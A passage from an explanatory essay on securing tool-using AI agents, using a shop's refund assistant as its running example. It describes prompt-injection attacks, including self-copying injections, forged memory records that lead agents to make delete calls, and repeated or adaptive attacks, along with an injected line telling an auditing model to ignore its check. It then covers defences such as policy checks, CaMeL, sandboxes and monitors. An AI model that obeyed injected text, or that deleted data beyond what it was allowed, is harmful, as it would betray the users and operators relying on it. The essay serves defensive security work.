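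Poisoned text can also spread through ordinary records. Suppose the assistant copies part of the complaint into the notes on order 88310. A second agent, which prepares the weekly accounts, may then read those notes through the order server, which the shop runs itself and trusts. Filters based on authorship can also miss copied text. GitHub's lockdown mode checks which account posted a comment, but an agent usually posts from its user's account, so an outsider's words could appear under a trusted name. Avoiding this would require software that tracks where each piece of text originally came from.

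Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next, like computer worms. The shop's assistant could spread such an injection, because it reads text from strangers and sends email that other companies' agents may read. If it did, the shop would have to delete the original ticket and also check every note, record and message that the assistant wrote after reading it.

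## What changes when the same request can produce different calls

If an employee gives the shop's assistant ticket 4127 twice, it may propose a refund the first time and a question to the customer the second. A program is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input, and language models usually are. Discussions of AI agents often use "non-deterministic" to cover several different problems. Chance can make a model respond differently to the same context. A small change in the context, the settings or the model version can also change the response, even when chance plays no part. And because a model has no firm line between instructions and data, a sentence in a customer's ticket can work as an instruction.

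Developers can remove the randomness, though this has drawbacks. The model would still be sensitive to small changes in its input, and a hostile ticket that misled it once would mislead it every time the input was the same.

The NSA calls non-deterministic behaviour a relatively new challenge that traditional security practice often doesn't cover. In its example of a travel assistant, one agent connects a user's request with an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats it as a new query. The NSA attributes the difference to "probabilistic interpretation of prior context" and warns that an attacker could prepare an agent's context to cause an unsafe outcome. This conflates randomness with differences in context. Agents with different histories can respond differently even if neither behaves randomly, and an attacker who prepares the context benefits from a model that reacts to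 it predictably.

### Chance, and what remains of it at temperature zero

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much room chance gets. If token *i* has the score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

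$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens. The most likely token has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2.

Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a single different token can change everything after it. In a chat, this often changes only the wording, but in Hydari and Iqbal's example, which is also a refund agent, it can change the action. Two runs start with the same text until one token differs, and then one run looks up the order while the other passes the case to a human. The tools then return different data, which moves the runs further apart.

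At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. This should give the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All of the responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

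The cause is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a program can compute (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the text, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

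Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware. SGLang can also repeat its random draws at higher temperatures if the caller supplies a seed, the number used to generate them.

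An organization that runs its own model can therefore have repeatable outputs, but one that rents a model generally can't count on them. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and offers a seed setting and a "fingerprint" of the server's configuration to help developers track changes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions requested from OpenAI with fixed seeds diverged rarely, and mostly at a small number of token positions.

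*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but are significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The shop's assistant will therefore probably handle clear cases the same way every time and vary on borderline ones, such as a lid the customer may have cracked.

### Small changes in the set-up

The same model can follow a forged instruction in 4% of trials under one set-up and in all of them under another, and chance can't explain the difference. Leong (2026) measured such differences in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. Leong replaced the study's headline results in October 2026, so the original August version is no longer a sound source for them.

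The agent in the study manages files and has a tool that deletes them. Its memory holds a record with an instruction to preserve a certain folder and a forged record with an instruction to clean up. In the main experiment, Leong tested each of 29 models ten times on each of 50 versions of the forged record, in a simulation that deleted nothing. Excluding failed requests left 14,294 trials.

Even the scoring rule greatly affected the measured rate. Averaged over the 29 models, 1.21% of trials included a delete call that named the protected folder. The rate was 12.9% if deleting a folder that contained it also counted, and 20.2% if every delete call counted. The 12.9% figure seems the most sensible, because deleting a folder normally deletes its contents. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, whereas the rule behind the 1.21% was fixed in advance.

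Further experiments varied the set-up for the same model. The percentages are the share of trials in which the model made the delete call.

| What changed | Model | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, from no ban on deletion to an explicit ban | o4-mini | 96% | 40.5% |
| The forged text, from one fixed version to ten new ones | o4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| The end of the conversation, from a tool result to a user message | GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% | 5.2% |
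| The same change | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.2% | 54.8% |
| The wording of an instruction to check the record first | GPT-4.1-mini | 4% | 100% |
| The server configuration behind the same model name | GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 21.6% |

The first two rows come from an experiment that tested each model 200 times on every combination of two system prompts and two sets of forged texts. A ban in the system prompt helped o4-mini, but it still failed often on the fixed text. For the third and fourth rows, Leong sent the same 50 texts to eight models in two message formats. The formats differed in more than the final message, so the order alone may not explain the change in results. The important result for the shop is that switching formats made one model safer and another much less safe.

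The last row compares 126 trials with 74 under the same system prompt and type of forged text. A model's name therefore doesn't fully identify what answers the request. Leong also saw GPT-5.4 go from 100% in July to 0% in August, but the test script and wording had also changed, so a model update is only one possible explanation.

Leong ran each text ten times, which helps to separate chance from sensitivity to the text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 97% of the variation was between texts, so the model did nearly the same thing each time it read a particular text. With GPT-5 nano, practically all of the variation was between repeats of the same text. Removing the randomness would make GPT-5 nano's behaviour on each text more uniform but would change Gemini 2.5 Flash's behaviour very little.

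The percentages are poor estimates of how often agents fail in general, though the comparisons within one model remain informative. Leong worked alone, released no data or code with the October version, and chose models by availability. Many of those models are well behind the current ones. Leong reached the hosted models through an intermediary service that may not have reported which version was running.

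### What fixed outputs would leave

Suppose the shop accepts the loss of speed and runs a model whose output depends only on its context. The employee could then get the same call by repeating a request in an identical context, but the context would rarely be identical. Tickets have different numbers and dates, the order database changes, and a server may edit a tool description. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a database row fixed or prevent a request from timing out.

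An attacker can also change the context deliberately, and repeatable outputs don't stop that. In one of Leong's tests, two open models had read-only access and always took the highest-scoring token. Given one particular forged record, both issued the delete call in all 50 repeats, which shows that a model can make the same wrong call every time. In another test, with 50 different records and random sampling, neither model issued the delete call. The two tests differ in several ways, so they don't show that sampling is safer.

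Fixed outputs might even help some attackers by making private tests more useful. Someone with access to the same model could try out tickets in private and submit only one that works. They would have to guess the rest of the context, including the shop's instructions, so a ticket that worked in private could still fail.

### One attempt and a hundred

If the model's response does vary, an attacker who fails can simply try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

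$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The attacker can get several attempts from one ticket, because the model reads the hostile text again whenever a colleague opens the ticket in a new session or the host retries a model call that timed out.

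The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, but real measurements show that this assumption can be misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by CAISI, a US institute within the standards agency NIST. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools for email, banking and similar work, to test an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scenario combined a legitimate task with an indirect prompt injection, which succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

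The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing a stranger the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, 99.98% would have succeeded within ten tries, and fewer than one in a billion would have failed 25 times. Since a fifth still failed, some attacks must have been much harder than others. For example, both averages would fit if 20% of the attacks could never succeed and the others had about a 71% chance on each try. Then an attack that had failed once would have only a 38% chance on its second try, because the failure makes it more likely that the attack is one that can never succeed.

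Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore exaggerates what repetition alone can do. But attackers can also change the text. Before these tests, CAISI and its British counterpart had developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they hadn't used for development. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. This rise is much larger than the one from 25 repetitions, although the two experiments used different tasks.

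Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and its rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the same flattening appears in newer results. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. At a constant 17.8% per attempt, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. The last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, in which case each scenario changed the result by seven points.

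None of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. The kind of work mattered more than the number of attempts for this model, so the shop couldn't apply the coding result to an agent that reads customers' tickets.

The success rate for a single attempt is also hard to infer from a rate measured over several. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, for instance, counts success within 15 attempts. If all the test cases were equally hard, the rate per attempt would be about 0.13%. If 2.0% of the cases succeeded on every attempt and the rest never did, it would be 2.0%. The published figure is consistent with any rate in that range.

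### What a test can show

A developer who sees one attack on the shop's assistant fail has learned very little about how often that attack would succeed. After *n* failures in a row, under the same assumption of independent attempts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failed attacks in a row | Upper limit for the success rate |
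|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the attacks tested, not to any text an attacker might write. They are also too optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. In one of Leong's experiments, each set of 150 trials was ten records repeated 15 times, which provides much less information than 150 different records. For the 1.21% result, accounting for the similarity of trials on the same model made the statistical interval 4.5 times as wide.

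Some apparent successes aren't evidence of security, because an agent that does nothing also passes a test of whether it resists attacks. In another of Leong's experiments, all 500 trials with GPT-5.5 failed because the service rejected the temperature setting, but the test software recorded each one as a resisted attack. GPT-5.5 did resist all 500 attacks when Leong repeated the trials properly, but the first run was no evidence of that. Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted every attack in one message format, but in that format it also carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorised.

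The shop should therefore ask its vendors how many different attacks they tried, how often they repeated each one and what the uncertainty interval is for the success rate. It also needs to know the model version, the settings and what counted as a success. CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each attacker task, because a low success rate for stealing all of a user's files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

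Fixed outputs are useful for testing, even though they don't make the agent secure. If a developer edits only a tool description and the outputs change, chance can't be the reason. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using fixed outputs to find the causes of changes, but measuring the live system over many runs. The shop would have to repeat its tests whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed, because the provider may have switched servers.

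### Approval covers one call

An employee who approves a refund approves a particular order and amount, so the host has to send exactly the approved call. If the host asked the model for the call again after the approval, the model might write a different one. MCP's confirmation procedure in version 2026-07-28 avoids this because the client resends the original call.

Approving a kind of behaviour is riskier. Suppose a manager watches the assistant handle 20 tickets correctly and then lets it issue refunds unsupervised. By the table above, 20 correct runs are compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%. The manager has also seen text from only 20 customers, probably none of it hostile. "Always allow" has the same weakness, even for someone who isn't tired of prompts, because it approves calls the model hasn't written yet.

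If the employee refuses a refund, the model may propose it again with different arguments or a better explanation. Suppose the employee has a 90% chance of catching a bad refund each time. After ten independent proposals, there is a 65% chance that the employee has approved at least one. A host can limit these repeated attempts, including any caused by hostile text in the model's context, by stopping the task after a refusal.

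### Investigating a call that may not happen again

When a conventional program pays a wrong refund, a developer can often reproduce the error by entering the same data. With the shop's assistant, a rerun may not repeat the error even if the ticket caused it. If the error happens in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent reruns will show it.

The refund also changes what the model reads in a rerun. The order server now shows that order 88310 has already been refunded, so the model may not propose another refund. Investigators need the data as it was before the refund, and they need stand-ins for the tools that pay refunds and send emails, or the rerun could pay the customer again. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using copies of the earlier data and recorded tool results.

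Their list of what to log includes the complete context, the model's output, the tool call, the result, any retries and the outcome of any checks. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters and identities involved in each call and, if possible, a hash of the result. A hash can confirm that a stored result is genuine, but it can't replace the text that the model read. If the model is rented, the shop should also record its exact version and any server fingerprint.

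A complete log shows what the model read and what it proposed, even if a rerun produces different calls. It doesn't show whether a particular sentence in the ticket caused the refund. To test that, the investigators could run the recorded case 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If the model proposed the refund 40 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence would be the likely cause, though the original refund might still have happened without it.

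### Thousands of ordinary calls

Small error rates also add up when nobody is attacking. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 200 requests a day with four tool calls each, and one call in a thousand goes wrong, perhaps because the model swaps two digits in an order number. The shop should expect about 24 wrong calls in 30 days. But if the errors are independent, any given day has a 45% chance of having none, so a one-day trial could easily show no errors.

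If the errors aren't independent, the expected number stays the same, but they can cluster. An update might make the model misread one date format, so that a month without errors is followed by a day with dozens. A budget based on the average month would not cover that day.

The host could reduce errors caused by chance by running the model three times and acting only if all three proposals agree. If each run had an independent 1% chance of making the same slip, all three would make it once in a million cases. This check is much weaker against hostile text, because all three runs read the same ticket. If a ticket misleads the model 90% of the time, all three runs will follow it in about 73% of cases. The check also triples the shop's bill for the model.

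### People and dice are unpredictable too

A fair objection is that shops already rely on unpredictable people. Two employees may decide differently about the same cracked lid, and one employee may decide differently on different days. Shops manage this with training, spot checks and a budget for losses, and they don't require anyone to be deterministic.

Engineers also trust programs that use chance on purpose. Encryption software needs large prime numbers and often finds them with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks a number against randomly chosen values. The chance of accepting a number that isn't prime is at most one in four after one round and below one in a trillion after 20. Engineers don't consider this a security hole, so the shop could reasonably ask why a small enough chance of failure isn't also acceptable for an AI agent.

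The objection holds for accidental errors, because a loss budget is meant to cover errors that can't be predicted. A shop that loses €39 a few times a month through swapped digits can compare that loss with the cost of employees' mistakes. An attacker is harder to budget for, because they can choose the input and try again.

The Miller–Rabin test's limit of one in four is proven for every number that isn't prime, including one that an attacker has picked. An attack success rate is only an average over the texts in one test, and nobody has proved a similar limit for all the texts that a customer could write. The rate CAISI measured rose from 11% to 81% when the attacker wrote new texts. Repetition makes the prime test more reliable, but it makes a successful injection more likely.

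Fraudsters can also choose their words and call back when they target people, but an employee who has refused the same strange request three times will probably become suspicious and warn the others. An assistant that starts each ticket with a fresh context has no record of earlier attempts unless other software keeps one. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, whereas employees differ. In the public red-teaming competition, a single template even worked on nine different models.

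The shop can therefore use probability to decide how much checking is worthwhile and how many small losses it can bear, but a measured rate can't guarantee that something will never happen. To guarantee that no refund exceeds €500, the shop needs a limit that holds for every call the model could propose, including calls it has never proposed in a test.

Tests can't cover every possible call individually. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. They recommend checking an agent's actions and arguments before execution. For example, a fixed rule outside the model can reject every refund above €500, so nobody needs to predict which ticket, setting or random draw will produce one.

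## Controls that hold whatever the model chooses

A €500 refund limit that the order server enforces applies to every call, whereas an instruction in the prompt only makes a larger refund less likely.

### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

Training a model to resist prompt injection, filtering out hostile text and putting warnings in the prompt all reduce how many bad calls a model proposes, but they do not rule them out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends training as a first filter because an independent check on each call then has fewer bad calls to stop.

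Filters and prompt warnings have generally looked strong against fixed sets of attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks raised the success rate against two such defences from as low as 1% to above 95%. Training has held up better, but not completely. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget.

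Ordinary code can do better if it has something definite to look for, such as a known secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while application code that checked the model's replies let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Code can't detect a bad reason for a refund by searching the call, so the shop has to limit what its refund calls can do.

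### Narrow tools and credentials

Narrow tools, such as a refund tool that accepts only an order number, work best with narrow credentials. The order server only needs to read orders and record refunds. If its database account is limited to those permissions, someone who exploits a flaw in the server's code can't use the account to delete tables or change prices.

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends an OAuth extension that can limit a request to particular resources or tool parameters. A token might then permit only a refund of order 88310, but the shop would need a new token for every refund.

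The NSA advises grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a weather tool is kept apart from tools for health or financial records. This separation is hard for the shop because its assistant needs both tickets and order records.

### A policy check on the refund

A policy check is ordinary code that runs after the model has written a call and before the server carries it out. For the shop's refund, it might look like this:

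```python
def check_refund(employee, ticket, order, paid_today):
    if not employee.may_refund:
        return "refuse"
    if order.customer != ticket.customer:
        return "refuse"
    if order.refunded or order.days_since_delivery > 30:
        return "refuse"
    if paid_today + order.price > 500:
        return "ask a manager"
    return "allow"
```

The second test stops the refund if the model swaps two digits and picks a stranger's order. The third stops the refund of a kettle that arrived fifty days ago. The last test limits what an attacker can gain from many refunds that are each too small to notice. The order server has to reserve the amount before it pays, or two calls that arrive at the same moment could both pass.

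These limits hold for every call that goes through the check, provided the code is correct and the facts it relies on are true. Those facts must therefore come from sources the ticket's author can't write to. The employee's permission comes from the access token and the order's details from the shop's database. The customer's identity should come from the help-desk login, not the ticket's text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor built on this principle. The monitor ignores any claim of authority in retrieved documents, the model's own text or the call's arguments, so claiming a manager's approval in a ticket has no effect.

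*ToolFence* (2026) adds rules about where arguments come from and how often the agent may use a tool. If a rule requires the order number to come from a lookup, the monitor searches the lookup's output for that number and blocks the call if the lookup never ran. A limit of one refund per task would stop a ticket from triggering a second refund while the employee is still working on the first.

### Rules that follow the data

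Data-origin tracking extends this idea by attaching labels to data and letting the rules refer to those labels. This is useful because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, a text can influence an agent to behave unsafely even if its content looks harmless.

Suppose a hostile ticket leads the model to email another customer's address to the attacker. If the address is labeled as readable only by staff and that customer, a rule can block any email that would send it to anyone else, however harmless the email looks.

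Labels are hard to carry through a language model because it mixes all the text it reads. A cautious system gives everything the model writes the least trusted label in its context. Once the assistant has read a ticket, every refund it proposes counts as influenced by the customer, so a strict rule would block legitimate refunds too. Less cautious systems miss some influences. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* tracks only registered data and known transformations, so it can miss a paraphrase.

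*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system, AttnLocate, that uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the output draws on each part of the context. AttnLocate finds the passage that seems to have steered a call, then checks whether the passage's source had the authority to do so. In testing, it caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and raised false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate ones. This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that every unauthorised call will be caught. The shop could use AttnLocate only if it ran its own model or its vendor built the system in.

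### Keeping the planner away from the ticket

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids much of this difficulty by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. One plans and the other reads. For the shop, the planning model would receive only the employee's request and the shop's rules, and would write a short program:

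```python
ticket = get_ticket("4127")
order_id = extract(ticket, "order number")
damaged = extract(ticket, "did the goods arrive damaged?")
order = get_order(order_id)
if damaged and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    refund_order(order_id)
```

The reading model has no tools and only answers the two `extract` questions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy check inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call.

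A hostile ticket can't add a step to this program, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone fetched the ticket. Since the program sends no email, the ticket can't make it send one. But the ticket can lead the reading model to answer that the goods arrived damaged, or to return a different order number. The labels show that both answers came from the customer. The shop's policy has to accept some answers like these, because the shop's staff also take customers' word about damage.

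The program also has to suit a ticket that the planning model hasn't read. If the customer wants a replacement lid instead of a refund, the program has no step for that.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every refund must eventually lead to an email to the customer". CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks rules like this on every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as an example and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

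### What a proof covers

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. The proofs compare the real agent with one that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what the comparison agent could also reveal.

Suppose a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's main theorem shows that the agent is then secure in this sense, whatever the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one call and that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. It also assumes that the attacker can read the messages it receives but can't time them.

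A tool must be withdrawn before an attacker can exploit it. In one example, the agent reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool. After reading the secret and before giving up the tool, the agent can follow instructions injected through the email and send the secret out.

Dongol also shows why an approval should cover exact arguments. In one example, a user approves the next call to a sending tool, and an injection uses that approval to send private data, so the user's own reply never goes out. If the user approves the exact reply instead, the injection can't send anything else, and an attacker can learn something only by timing the messages. A production system described in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) applies this principle by tying each approval to a hash of the request.

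Under the theorem's rule, the shop would have to withdraw the refund and email tools as soon as the assistant opens a ticket, so the assistant could only draft refunds. Dongol's definition doesn't account for this loss, so an agent that isn't allowed to call any tools would satisfy it. The proofs cover only data leaks, not harmful actions that reveal no data, such as an undeserved refund. They also don't cover agents whose model chooses every call, which is the usual arrangement in MCP.

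### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Policy checks work only if the server's code does what its developers intended. A sandbox limits the damage when the code misbehaves. The order server needs to reach its database, the payment company and the login service, and the operating system can deny it everything else. With those limits in place, someone who exploits a command injection flaw can't use the server to read unrelated files or contact other machines.

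The NSA recommends operating-system features such as AppArmor and SELinux for this purpose. Developers often ship servers in containers, but the coalition warns against treating these as a strong boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

A sandbox can also be used to test a server before installing it. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, put recognisable values into files, environment variables and tool arguments, then looked for them in the output that a model would read. They found at least one of these values in the output of 12 of the 33 projects they tested this way. A few of those servers may only have repeated their arguments, which is often harmless. A clean result proves little, because the search can miss an encrypted or compressed value.

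The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only listed addresses and access methods. Such a proxy can block unexpected destinations, but it can't prevent misuse of permitted ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can still make it put sensitive data into a plausible message.

The shop could prevent this by putting its own server in front of the email provider's. The shop's tool would accept an order number and a choice of standard messages, and the server would look up the customer's address and fill in the text. The model could no longer write to a stranger or include another customer's details, but it also couldn't answer an unusual question.

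### One gateway for three servers

The shop can't add a policy check to the help-desk company's server, but it can put a gateway between its clients and all three servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes one that sorts tools into allowed, forbidden and sensitive, handles approvals and limits how often each agent may call tools. It also scans results for injections, exposed credentials and web addresses that could carry data out. The tool lists and call limits are fixed rules, but the injection scan is a filter and, like any filter, can miss hostile text.

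A gateway can also enforce rules that no single server could. For example, it passes the ticket to the host and later receives the request to send an email, so it can refuse emails to new addresses after it has delivered an outsider's text. Version 2026-07-28 of MCP has no sessions, so the host would have to supply an identifier that links related calls.

The production system in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* also adapts the tool list to each user by removing forbidden tools and writing the policy's limits into the argument schemas. This makes the model less likely to propose a forbidden call, but the system still checks every call because a model or a malicious client may ignore the list. The paper's measurements cover a simpler released version, so they don't show how well the production system works.

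A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. The order server should therefore refuse direct connections, and a local server that uses stdio needs separate protection because it exchanges messages directly with the client. The coalition recommends gateways mainly for central logging. The NSA cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still maturing and need care around sensitive data.

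### Logs that tie each call to its cause

Logs help the shop find out why a check allowed a refund, but they don't stop the refund. The coalition wants the prompt behind each call logged. The host has to supply that prompt because a gateway doesn't receive the whole conversation.

The policy check should log its own decisions too. The system in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* ties each approval to the person who gave it and the version of the policy in force. With that record, the shop could tell after a bad refund whether the call had passed the current rules or an older set.

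Refused calls are also worth logging. The NSA recommends sending MCP logs to an organisation's existing security monitoring and looking for unexpected tool calls. Ten refused refunds after one ticket suggest an attack, and staff can block the ticket's sender before a refund goes through.

### What recent systems block and what they cost

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns the limits on an agent's actions from the agent's earlier legitimate runs, so nobody has to write them. For each proposed action, a classifier examines the sequence of calls and the origin of the arguments. If the result is unclear, the system checks whether the sensitive values are familiar and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining cases, which made up 3.1% of actions in the main test with a trained classifier.

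One evaluation compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and with Progent, which enforces written rules for each tool. It used tasks from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a similar test that covers areas such as shopping.

| System | Successful attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.46 s |
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on the runs that shaped them | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.46 s |
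| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier on new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.30 s |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.26 s |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.60 s |

The paper's headline figures are in the second row. The first row better indicates how the system would handle unfamiliar tasks, although there were only 126 legitimate runs in total. Progent's figures come from policies that drew on the test environments, so they are more comparable to those in the second row.

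CaMeL's low share of legitimate runs contrasts with an earlier summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which said that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. The added tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, which are hard to plan in advance. They also ran the competing systems themselves, and a team more familiar with CaMeL might have got better results from it.

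CaMeL's design guarantees that a ticket can't add a call to the plan, but not that the values in the planned calls are right. That gap may explain some of the attacks it missed. Agent-Sentry offers a measured improvement rather than a guarantee. It relies partly on the agent's own reports of where its arguments came from, and Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it can't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real. A polite ticket with a false story about a cracked lid would be just as hard to stop.

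*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to audit each tool call. The auditing model receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up history of earlier calls, but not the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal and whether the arguments match the request. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call.

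With AgentVisor, the overall attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the agent carried out the injected task, fell to 0.65%, and task completion fell by an average of 1.45%. Runs took about 1.4 times as long without an attack and up to 2.3 times as long with one. However, in the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, six of the seven styles of indirect attack succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. The seventh style is a more informative test, and AgentVisor cut its success rate from 45.14% to 0.69%.

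Under indirect attack, the agent completed 67% of the tasks when it could revise its calls, but 13% when the auditing model only blocked them. However, a revised call runs without another audit, so the audit can't guarantee what the agent finally does. Ying and colleagues also tested mainly hand-written attacks. One variant, an instruction to the auditing model to ignore its security check, failed, but a persistent attacker would try much more.

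### Where fixed rules run out

Someone has to write a policy before the situation it covers arises. The shop's thirty-day rule depends on a delivery date, and a lost parcel doesn't have one. The code above would need another branch for this case, and staff would have to handle those refunds until someone added it.

Allow lists have a similar problem. In one of the Agent-Sentry tests, the same email address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. Sequeira and Iqbal point out that Progent had to either permit the address and let the attack through or forbid it and block legitimate tasks. On their larger and more varied set of tasks, Progent allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs.

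A model can help write the policy. In *MasDrift* (2026), a separate agent turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool. Each rule allows a call, requires confirmation or denies it. A hostile ticket can't influence these rules if the agent writes them before anyone opens the ticket. But the agent may misunderstand the request, and an employee who asks for a refund "if the rules allow it" has authorised the tool that the attacker wants to use.

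Even a perfect policy can allow a wrong tool call, such as a refund for a lid that was never cracked. The shop's code guarantees only that refunds won't total more than €500 a day without a manager's approval.

The check also needs facts that MCP doesn't carry in a standard form. To compare the order's customer with the ticket's, the order server must know which ticket the employee is working on, but the refund call contains only an order number. The host could add the ticket number, but the order server would then have to trust the host. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes more generally how a tool's name doesn't define what data a call will read or what effects it will have. The paper's system therefore translates each call into a common description, so that one rule can allow reading local files and forbid writing to outside networks, whichever tool is involved. Someone still has to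 verify that the translation matches what each tool does.

### Official recommendations, stage by stage

The NSA and the coalition recommend many of the same controls, but MCP itself requires less. Since its first version, it has required servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. The table combines these requirements with other rules from the specification.

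| Stage | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | MCP specification | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advertisement | Verify the origin of newly discovered tools | Allow only reviewed servers with signed code | Clients must distrust annotations from untrusted servers | An approved server turns hostile |
| Choice of call | Separate public tools from sensitive ones | Narrow tools; confirmation that users can't switch off | A person should be able to refuse calls | The call is allowed but the reason is wrong |
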